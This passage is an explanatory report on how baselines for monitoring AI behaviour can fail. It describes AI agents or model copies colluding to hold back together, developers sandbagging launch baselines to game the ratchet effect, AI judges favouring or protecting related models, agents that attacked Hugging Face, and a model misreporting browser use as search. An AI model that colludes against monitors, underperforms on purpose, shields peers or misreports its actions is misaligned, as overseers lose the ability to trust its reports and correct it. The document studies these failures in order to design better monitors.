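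Lazear and Rosen found that when workers differ in ability, weaker workers try to get into firms meant for stronger ones, but that handicaps let everyone compete efficiently if the employer knows each worker's ability in advance. A monitor that subtracts the usual gap between an AI system and its peers applies this kind of handicap.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a similar comparison for regulated monopolies. If a regulator lets a water company charge whatever its water costs to supply, the company has little reason to reduce those costs. Under Shleifer's scheme, the price each company receives depends on the costs of other, identical companies, so each chooses the socially efficient level of cost reduction. He notes that this closely resembles how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a set amount per type of case.

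In a simple example, three companies each spend 10 per household and could cut this to 8 through effort that costs them 1. The regulator pays each company the average cost of the other two, plus a fee of 1. Whatever the others do, a company is better off by 1 if it cuts its costs. But each makes 1 if none of them cuts and 0 if all three do, so they would all gain from an understanding that nobody cuts.

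A ranking of two salespeople has the same weakness, because it depends only on who sells more. If both sell 20% less, the same person wins the same prize. Holmström showed that comparing people's results can filter out luck that affects them all, but it also filters out a drop in effort that they all share.

Mookherjee (1984) showed that a payment scheme designed for several workers can have more than one stable outcome. The employer may intend one in which everybody works, while the workers all prefer another in which nobody works very hard. Laffont and Martimort (2000) studied people who have related private information and can secretly agree on what to report. The organiser can use the relationship between the reports to reach an efficient outcome if there are no such agreements, but even the best scheme loses some efficiency when there are. Tangerås (2002) extended this concern to regulated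 companies in a study of collusion-proof yardstick competition, in which the companies gain nothing by coordinating.

### A game with two agents

Two agents compete for a reward of 10. The one with the better result takes all of it, and they split it equally if they tie. Working lowers an agent's payoff by 4, and slacking doesn't lower it. The table gives their payoffs.

| | B works | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
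| A works | 1 each | A gets 6, B gets 0 |
| A slacks | A gets 0, B gets 6 | 5 each |

In a single round, both will work. If B works, A gets 1 by working and 0 by slacking. If B slacks, A gets 6 by working and 5 by slacking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, cooperating means that both slack, which is bad for the employer.

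Repetition gives the agents a way to enforce cooperation. Suppose each slacks as long as the other does, but works in every later round if the other ever works. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Slacking forever is worth 5/(1 − δ). An agent that breaks the arrangement gets 6 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). The arrangement is stable if

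5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.2. If the agents care about the future as much as the present, δ is just the probability of another round, and even a 20% chance is enough. A monitor that runs every week easily exceeds that.

Even if collusion is stable, the agents may not collude, because working in every round is also stable. Each needs some reason to expect the other to slack. They also have to know what the other did, and noisy scores can make an agent that slacked as agreed look as if it worked. If both know which round is the last, they will work in it. Working in the round before then loses them no future cooperation, so they will work in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

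A larger group makes collusion harder, because one defector can take everybody's share. If the reward grows to 5 per agent, *n* agents need a discount factor of (5n − 9)/(5n − 5) to collude. This is 0.8 for a leading developer and four rivals, and 0.91 for ten agents. A comparison with few peers is therefore easier to rig, as well as noisier.

### Adding an absolute minimum standard

Suppose the employer also sets a minimum that an agent can reach only by working. If both slack, both get nothing, so the original arrangement is now worthless to them. But the effect of the minimum depends on who gets the share that an agent forfeits by falling short.

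If an agent that falls short forfeits its 5 to its rival, the two agents can take turns working in alternate rounds. The one that works collects 10, for a payoff of 6 after subtracting 4 for effort, while the other gets 0. Each averages 3, three times what they would get by both working, and this arrangement is also stable at discount factors of 0.2 or higher. If the employer instead keeps the 5 forfeited by each agent that falls short, the one that works gets only 5 − 4 = 1. Taking turns then averages 0.5, and neither agent can gain by slacking.

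If meeting the standard takes less than full effort, both agents can do just enough to pass. If it takes effort *m*, each gets 5 − *m*, while a defector who makes the full effort still gets 6. The arrangement is stable if δ ≥ (1 + *m*)/5, so a higher standard makes it harder to sustain.

| Cost of meeting the standard | Payoff from doing just enough | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no standard) | 5 | 0.2 |
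| 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 (full effort) | 1 | Nothing to gain |

A weak standard therefore limits how far the agents can lower their performance together and makes their collusion harder to sustain, but only a demanding standard removes the incentive to collude.

Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta (2021), in *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, reached a related conclusion in a model where agents such as sensors receive payment for noisy results. The pay in their model doesn't depend on rank. An agent with output X₁ earns

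X₁(λ − X₁ − X₂),

where λ is set by the organiser and X₂ is the other agent's output. Each agent therefore earns less per unit when the other produces more. If both have an ability of 1 on the paper's scale, each chooses an effort of 0.25λ when acting alone. If they collude to imitate a single agent, each can lower its effort to 0.17λ. Leaving out the noise, each is then about 4% better off, while the organiser gets a third less output. The organiser's loss can be far larger than what the agents gain.

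If the agents and the organiser interact only a limited number of times, the agents can profit from colluding even when the organiser knows their exact abilities. If they interact endlessly, the organiser can deter collusion by averaging each agent's last *n* outputs and comparing the average with the level the model predicts for an honest agent. If both averages are too far from their predicted levels, the organiser penalises both agents from then on. Repetition helps the organiser in this model by making the averages more precise, whereas in the simple game above it helped the agents by letting them punish a defector.

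A smaller tolerance requires more data. If random noise can move an output anywhere within a 20-point range, and the organiser tolerates a deviation of 3 points, 82 outputs are enough to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% for one honest agent. A tolerance of 1 point requires 738 outputs.

This test works because it compares each agent with an absolute level, which the other agent can't lower. But it would be hard to use on AI services, because the organiser has to know what an honest agent would produce, and nobody knows in advance what a new model ought to score. Aguiar and colleagues also assume that noise is independent across agents. If a judge became 4 points stricter, both averages would fall beyond the 3-point tolerance and the organiser would punish two honest agents. An absolute standard therefore prevents collusion but brings back the common shock that the comparison was meant to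 remove.

### Fruit pickers under two pay schemes

People do hold back in this way at work, according to *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005). The study used personnel records from a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme mid-season. At first, a picker's hourly pay depended on how much they picked relative to the average worker in the same field that day. Someone who picked 6 kilograms an hour when the average was 5 earned 1.2 times the standard wage. If everyone had picked 20% less, everyone's pay would have stayed the same. The farm then switched to piece rates, which paid each worker for every kilogram they picked.

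The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay, rising from about 5 kilograms an hour to about 8. Under relative pay, every extra kilogram lowered the earnings of the other people in the field, and Bandiera and colleagues conclude that workers partly took this into account. They did so more when they worked alongside friends.

All the workers changed pay schemes on the same day, so the main figure is itself a comparison with a historical baseline, and riper fruit or more practice could have contributed to it. But the workers didn't hold back under relative pay when they picked a second type of fruit, which grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid them from one another. That is hard to explain by practice. It also counts against kindness as the only motive, because kind workers would have held back behind the shrubs too. The workers seem to have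 cooperated when others could see them and respond.

AI developers can easily see each other's results, since they publish benchmark scores and anybody can test a rival's public model. In that respect they resemble pickers in an open field. But the pickers lost nothing when they all slowed down, and a developer that lets its product stagnate may lose customers to a newcomer outside the arrangement. The parallel is closer for work that customers can't see, such as testing for rare unsafe behaviour.

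A company can also improve its rank by harming its rivals' performance. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, asked whether the risk of such sabotage discourages firms from basing chief executives' pay on performance relative to rivals. They compared ordinary firms with members of illegal cartels, which have reason not to fight one another. Cartel members that used relative pay compared themselves with more similar firms, and firms were more likely to drop relative pay within a year of their cartel being broken up. Relative pay was associated with higher advertising spending only outside cartels. The findings are consistent with firms avoiding relative pay when it would set off a costly fight, but the evidence is indirect.

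For AI services, sabotage might mean flooding a rival's endpoint with requests during a test or organising votes against it on a public ranking. The monitored system would then appear to improve by comparison without having changed. The tester would detect this by also checking whether the rival's results had fallen suddenly from their own past level.

### The ratchet effect

No agreement among peers can lower a historical baseline, but the monitored party can influence it alone. Good performance today raises the standard for tomorrow, which is a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Weitzman gave it a mathematical form in 1980. In a simple version, a worker earns a bonus for each unit above a target, and the employer then updates the target:

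new target = old target + λ(performance − old target).

Here λ is the share of any surplus that the employer builds into the next target. An extra unit of work earns its bonus once but makes every later target harder. Once these later losses are subtracted, the share of the bonus that remains is

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, a worker keeps the whole bonus if the target never changes (λ = 0), 18% of it if the target moves halfway towards the latest result each time, and 10% if the target moves all the way.

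Frequent monitoring makes this worse because future payments are discounted little between tests. Suppose a customer pays a developer for beating its average score over the previous four weeks. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, an extra point this week is worth only 2.5% of its apparent value, because it raises the baseline for the next four weeks. A developer that could raise its score from 87% to 90% for a month, by giving the model more time to reason, might prefer to leave it at 87%. The higher score would bring in a little extra money at first, but returning to 87% would then look like a decline.

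A fixed baseline removes the ratchet after launch but gives the developer a reason to lower the system's score at launch. If the developer holds back one point while the tester records the baseline, it loses one point's bonus once and gains the same amount in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth nine times the loss. The developer could do this without changing the weights, for example by launching with a low reasoning effort.

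Developers also have a strong reason to inflate their scores during launch week, since high scores attract customers and press coverage. If a company gives its new model extra computing power for the first few weeks, the baseline will be too high, and normal service will later look like degradation. Testers can protect themselves against baselines that are too high or too low by recording the settings and collecting the baseline on dates the developer doesn't know in advance.

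Economists disagree about how to measure the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of high-level managers, shows that earlier tests can indicate an effect where none exists. It proposes asking managers how hard their targets are and checking whether their answers change after a good year. It applies this method to nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. A developer that holds back would be harder to study, because outsiders see only its score, not what it could have achieved.

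### When a comparison makes the ratchet stronger or weaker

Adding peers to a historical baseline makes the standard depend less on the monitored system's own record, but this doesn't always solve the problem. Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect*, offer theory and evidence that including peers' past performance in targets can reduce the ratchet effect. Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, analysed comparison under repeated evaluation and found that its longer-term effects can either add to its usual benefit or work against it, and can matter more than that benefit.

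A small calculation shows how both are possible. Suppose a worker's result is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally, and the employer sets the next target at the best estimate of the worker's ability. Without a peer, one extra point of performance raises the target by 0.5 points, because half of any surplus is probably luck. Now add one peer, whose ability has a correlation of *r* with the worker's and whose luck has a correlation of *s*. An extra point then raises the worker's own target by

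(2 − r(r + s)) / (4 − (r + s)²).

| What worker and peer have in common | Rise in the target per extra point |
|---|---|
| No peer | 0.50 |
| Luck only (s = 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Ability only (r = 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Both equally (r = s = 0.8) | 0.50 |

If the same luck affects the worker and the peer, the peer's result shows how much of the worker's result was luck, and the employer can be more confident that the rest was ability. The employer then adjusts the target more strongly in response to the worker's result, which gives the worker more reason to hold back. If the two share ability instead, the peer's result already shows much of what the employer wants to know, so the worker's own result affects the target less.

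Rival AI models that take the same tasks and face the same judge share much of their luck, as this theoretical model defines it. Using them as peers makes the comparison more accurate but can also strengthen the ratchet. The same AI model at another provider shares ability, so using it as the peer should weaken the ratchet. In either case, the standard rises and falls with the peers' results, so the developers could keep it low by all holding back together.

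### Do AI systems coordinate tacitly?

The clearest evidence that AI systems can collude comes from pricing. Hadfield and Koh survey studies in which separate AI agents repeatedly set prices and ended up charging more than they would in a competitive market. Some of these agents were reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from their profits, and later ones were language models. Hadfield and Koh also cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

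Researchers don't yet agree on why learning programs collude. One explanation in the survey is that they explore too little. A program that rarely tries a lower price may never discover that undercutting its rival would be profitable, and forcing it to experiment moves prices back towards the competitive level. Another explanation comes from simulated financial trading, where programs learned from random losses to avoid aggressive trades that would have been profitable in the long run. In both cases the programs behaved like a cartel because of how they learned, without any plan to cooperate.

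A pricing program earns a reward that depends on its rival's behaviour, can see the effects of that behaviour, and learns as it runs. A deployed assistant, by contrast, normally doesn't see its rivals' test scores, and its weights stay fixed between updates. The conditions would be more similar if a company trained several agents together and rewarded each for beating the others, or let them see a running scoreboard. Pricing results are therefore a warning about how to set up training and tests, but they are weak evidence of how often today's assistants hold back.

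Experiments with language models come closer to the two-agent game. According to Hadfield and Koh, a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues found that language models managed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, so a fair solution requires taking turns. If this carried over to monitoring, such models would find joint slacking easier than the turn-taking that an imperfect minimum standard allows. But the models were told they were playing a game and what the payoffs were, and newer models may be better at both kinds of cooperation.

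Copies of one system might not need repeated rounds to collude. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. In the two-agent game, each could run the rule "slack if the other program is identical to me, otherwise work". Two copies would both slack and get 5. If one program's rule were replaced with "always work", the two would no longer be identical, so the other would work too and the changed program would get only 1. Deployed models generally can't read one another's weights, but copies in one fleet may have good reason to expect the others to act as they do.

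The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated openly to break into an outside system, not to keep their scores in line with one another. Hadfield and Koh caution that there is still too little evidence on how AI agents behave and few benchmarks that test them in groups.

### Grading and protecting related models

An AI judge could also coordinate with the models it evaluates. In experiments by Goel et al. and Kim et al., AI judges were too generous to models that resembled them. These experiments are close to real monitoring, but they are evidence of bias, not collusion. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake isn't colluding, and neither experiment tested whether judges expected favours in return.

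The effect of collusion on a baseline depends on which systems receive inflated scores. Suppose four systems grade one another, so each has three graders. If two of them add 6 points to each other's scores, each gains 2 points on average, and a comparison makes the other two look worse than they are. If all four inflate one another's scores this way, every score rises by 6 points and the comparison doesn't reveal the inflation. A historical baseline would show the rise when the inflation began, but the inflated scores would then become part of the baseline.

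A monitor can limit favouritism between models by not letting systems grade their own peers, or by mixing in answers that people have already scored. A judge that is too generous only to related models will score those models' answers higher than people did. Hiding which model wrote an answer helps less if the judge recognises the style.

A bias measured on ordinary questions doesn't show whether an AI system would knowingly protect a peer. That question matters in cases like the Hugging Face investigation, which relied on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A proper test would have a model grade the same faulty work several times, changing only who appears to have written it (a copy of the model, a rival or a person) and whether a low grade would lead to the author's replacement. If the grades stayed the same, a tester would have better grounds for letting one model report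 on another.

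## Can either baseline show that behaviour is acceptably safe?

Both baselines measure differences, so a system can match its past and its peers and still be unsafe. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of risky requests, the same rate as last year and the same as its rivals now. Neither baseline would show a difference. They wouldn't show one if every system's rate had always been 6% either, and collecting more data wouldn't change that.

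To judge whether 1% is acceptable, somebody has to set a fixed limit and compare the system with it. The right limit depends on the harm, since 1% might be tolerable for clumsy dietary advice but not for instructions on making a nerve agent. It also depends on how many requests the system handles. One harmful answer in 10,000 means 100 a day at a million daily requests and 1,000 a day at ten million.

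Testing against a fixed limit requires a more accurate measurement than comparing with either baseline. A judge that misses the same share of harmful answers every month can still show whether the rate has gone up. But if it recognises only 77% of them, as Kaplan's classifier did, a true rate of 1.2% appears as 0.92%, which is under a limit of 1%. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors, for example on answers that people have already scored, and correct for them.

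### A standard that moves

Monitors often have a tolerance, like the one Richter and colleagues use, so that a small change doesn't raise an alarm. Suppose a company allows the harmful-answer rate to exceed last month's by up to 0.2 percentage points. The table shows what happens when a system and its peers all use the whole allowance every month.

| | Launch | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
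| Harmful-answer rate | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Change from the month before | – | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gap to peers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change since launch | – | +0.2 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Fixed limit of 2% | Within | Within | Over | Over |

The rate more than triples in a year, rising by 2.4 points, but the monthly rule never raises an alarm. If the same allowance applied to the total rise since launch, the alarm would go off in month 2.

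Reducing the monthly allowance to zero wouldn't solve the problem, because sampling noise would still hide small monthly rises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, a tester needs about 43,000 answers from each month. With 2,000 answers a month, the chance is about 9%, not much better than a 5% false-alarm rate. The rise over the whole year is far easier to detect, requiring only about 590 answers from launch and 590 from month 12.

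A comparative rule can let behaviour get steadily worse in the same way. If five developers may each be up to 0.2 points worse than their rivals' average a month earlier, all five can get 0.2 points worse every month without breaking the rule. This can happen without the developers colluding or even knowing about it.

### Counting rare harms

The most serious harms are also the rarest, and a measured baseline makes them harder to detect. Suppose a tester wants to tell a rate of 2 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 10,000, with 80% power and a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. If both rates come from samples of equal size, the usual approximation for small rates *p* and *q* gives

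n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (p + q) / (p − q)²,

which is about 235,000 cases for the monitored system and another 235,000 for its peer or its past. If the tester instead compares the system with a fixed limit *L* of 1 in 10,000, the number is

n = (1.96√L + 0.84√p)² / (p − L)²,

or about 99,000 cases in total.

The difference comes from sampling error in the baseline. Even 235,000 cases would contain only 23 or 24 harmful answers at the lower rate, and chance could easily add or remove five. A written limit has no sampling error. A historical record many times larger than the new sample, or a frozen reference that the tester can run very often, would have nearly the same advantage.

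These figures are for detecting a system that is too dangerous. Showing that a system is safe enough is a different task, because a test can miss a problem if it is too small. If a system gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3/n. A tester who has seen no harmful answers in 10,000 trials can therefore rule out rates above 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000.

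By the same formula, 30,000 trials without a harmful answer would show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a system whose true rate is half that limit would still fail this test 78% of the time by producing at least one harmful answer. To let such a system pass about 80% of the time, the tester needs roughly 195,000 trials and can accept up to 12 harmful answers.

| Question | Cases needed |
|---|---|
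| Is the rate double that of a measured peer or past? | 235,000 from each |
| Is the rate double a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000? | 99,000 |
| Is the rate below that limit, if no harmful answers appear? | 30,000 |
| Is it below the limit, if a system at half the limit should usually pass? | 195,000 |

A popular service handles 99,000 requests in minutes, so collecting a sample of that size is easier than judging it reliably. If the sample contained 10 or 20 harmful answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would add about 99 false flags, and most flags would be false. The cases must also be independent and resemble real use, so asking the same 100 questions 300 times each would not count as 30,000 trials.

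Counting cases is useless for a harm that would be unacceptable even once, such as a successful attack with a biological weapon. For such harms, regulators and developers instead set conditions on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

A comparison can support a claim of safety if somebody has already judged the reference safe. If an old model's risk is below the acceptable limit by some margin, and the new model's risk is higher by less than that margin, the new model is below the limit too. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning. Developers may sign the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, though the European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the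 most advanced models.

The Code's main test is fixed. Each developer defines "systemic risk tiers" by what a model can do. These must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer then adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It chooses the tiers itself but must justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

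Comparison comes in as a way to reduce the work. An existing model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk under three conditions:

- It was already on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
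- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to" the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models, and no other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

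Lower scores count as safer here because the benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous. A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by outside experts, and its developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update.

The reference model can be the developer's own earlier model or another developer's. The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about others for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. A competitor's closed model would rarely qualify, so in practice the baseline is mostly historical, and open models are the most likely models from other developers to compare against.

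The first condition is weak for models released before July 2025. Such a model can become a reference without being assessed under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe, so its safety may be presumed rather than established.

Equal scores can also be weak evidence. If two models each score about 50% on separate sets of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 19,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions. Samwald and colleagues address this by requiring developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

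Small increases could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't expressly stop a model that used the exemptions from becoming the next reference. A chain of such models could drift as the monthly rates in the table do. Every new reference must have been through the full assessment, with its own fixed tiers, which limits this drift. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

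Another rule also uses a current peer model as its baseline. The Code exempts a model from its requirements for protection against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. But the threshold rises as open models improve, and the exemption applies whether or not the open model is safe.

The Code uses peers more cautiously when something goes wrong. It gives a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason for a developer to reconsider its own safety case. A peer's fault then counts as a warning instead of being subtracted as part of the baseline.

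### Monitoring under Article 72

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some systems used by banks and the police. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of these systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to "evaluate the continuous compliance of AI systems" with the Act's requirements. A provider can't show compliance just by showing that a system is no worse than last year's version or a competitor's product.

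Article 72 sets no numerical limit, test size or alarm threshold. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. Until then, providers have to decide for themselves what data would be enough to show compliance, and a historical or comparative baseline may well be the easiest to report.

### Anthropic's commitments about its rivals

Anthropic used to describe its safety standard in absolute terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) cited a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations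 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some of the unconditional plans in effect set a fixed historical baseline. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its filters must stay at least as robust as the first version it used for this purpose. Three further commitments depend on competitors.

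| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and delay if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if necessary |
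| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these clauses requires Anthropic to lower its standards when rivals lower theirs. But if several companies have highly capable models and one of them can't show that its model is safe, neither commitment to delay applies. That could easily be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that isn't a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

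The definition of "highly capable" is demanding and rests partly on a historical baseline. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must be a plausible cause of the doubling. The July version adds that a steady overall rate doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because a steady trend may continue. A slowdown from other causes could therefore cancel out AI's contribution to the overall rate.

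It is unclear whether any of this applies yet. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a report that none of the company's current models had been found to exceed the threshold, but the assessment was continuing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

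### Should a safety standard depend on rivals?

The case for such clauses starts with the limits on what a single developer can change. Suppose 100 people a year would use a model to attempt a serious attack, and 90 of them would switch to an equally useful rival if the developer withdrew the model. Withdrawing it would then prevent only 10 attempts. The developer could also lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on leading models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

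Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, and its policy restricts how the company can use it. The company must assess the absolute risk from each threat and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules at least keep a favourable comparison from hiding a high absolute risk.

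Marginal risk can be a poor guide when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies offer models that could help with the same attack, and an attacker could use any of them. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks, so the five marginal risks add up to zero. But withdrawing all five models would prevent every attack that depends on them, and each company might have found that risk unacceptable if its model had been the only one available.

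The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. An attacker who can't use one model may switch to another. But when a company's agent breaks into somebody's systems during a test, as happened in 2026, the damage is additional, because a rival's equally unsafe agent would not have caused it instead.

Even for misuse, the risks from rivals' models aren't fixed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people's choices can change the size of AI's risks. A strict developer also reduces the risk from rivals' models if they copy its safeguards, while a lax one increases that risk if they copy its excuses.

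Critics also object that the best of a group may not be good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he applies this to Anthropic's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes others to follow, and considers the top itself "woefully inadequate". Whether he is right depends on the absolute size of the risks, which cannot be determined by ranking companies.

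A developer using a comparative baseline also has to judge its rivals' safety from outside, and it benefits commercially from concluding that they are too careless for its own promises to apply. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. Applying a fixed limit requires judgement too, but about the developer's own model, which the developer can test.

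Rivals' behaviour doesn't fully determine what a company does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. In the same post, Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Competition may explain the difference, although he said that even a short wait would stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

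## How can one monitor use both baselines?

Software companies already combine the two baselines in canary releases. A company gives the new version of its software to a small share of users, keeps everyone else on the old version, and compares the two groups. The old version is a historical baseline, but because it runs at the same time as the new one, it is also a comparative baseline.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services, shows how sending only a small share of traffic to a new version limits the damage. If the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, just 1% of all requests fail. A rise that small can go unnoticed among ordinary errors, so the company has to count errors separately for each version. Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents,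 according to Google Cloud.

### Running the old version at the same time

A company could instead replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. If the company releases the new version on a Monday, for example, it may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

Fresh copies of the old version are a better comparison than the servers already running it. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe a canary-testing tool that Google and Netflix developed together. A company using it sends perhaps 1% of its traffic to the new version and starts fresh copies of the old version for comparison. A server that has run for weeks has a cache full of frequently requested data, while a new server starts with an empty cache and may be slower at first even if the software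 is identical. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* therefore recommends starting both sets of servers at the same time, in equal numbers, with the same type and amount of traffic. Language models need similar care because their output varies slightly with hardware and server load.

Like other comparisons, a canary release can miss a decline that affects both versions, which often share databases and networks. Google recommends checking absolute measures as well. One version can also affect the other's results. If a chatbot's new version gives a confusing reply and the old version receives the follow-up question, the old version has a harder task. Assigning each conversation to a single version would prevent this.

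A canary test usually compares averages, which can hide a fault that badly affects a few users. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) give the example of the delay before a Netflix video starts. The average delay can stay the same while very long delays become more common. Their test compares the whole distribution. Such a test would also be useful for detecting a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, which badly affected only some sessions.

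Canary releases are short (Spinnaker suggests several hours), so they can miss slow effects on users. Each one is compared only with the previous version, so they can also miss small losses that add up across releases. Lindon and colleagues describe this as a strong concern.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI compares versions on real requests before any user sees the new one. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and replaced the last reply with one written by a new model. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method keeps the users' requests fixed, so a change in requests can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

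For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts with a historical baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The replay forecasts were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, and showed no significant advantage overall (p = 0.66). They did better on the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer for 8.

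Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model was the same, any large difference from its live behaviour had to come from the replay set-up, which explained most of the largest errors. It would therefore be safer to replay the old model as well and compare the two replays, because errors that affect both equally would cancel.

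They also found that the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this, but a single week's record is still a risky historical baseline.

Replayed conversations also have the advantage that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional evaluations.

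### Six steps for a weekly monitor

Canary releases and replays check a version around the time of its release. A monitor for the following months could work like this:

1. Fix the test set and the judge, and record every setting.
2. Each week, run the live system, several live peers and a frozen reference on the same tasks within the same few hours.
3. During a quiet period, when nothing seems to have changed, measure each system's usual score and its loading on common shocks.
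4. Compute how far the live system has moved from its usual score, after adjusting for the movement of the reference.
5. Add up these adjusted changes from week to week, so that a small but lasting decline becomes visible.
6. Check serious harms separately against a fixed limit.

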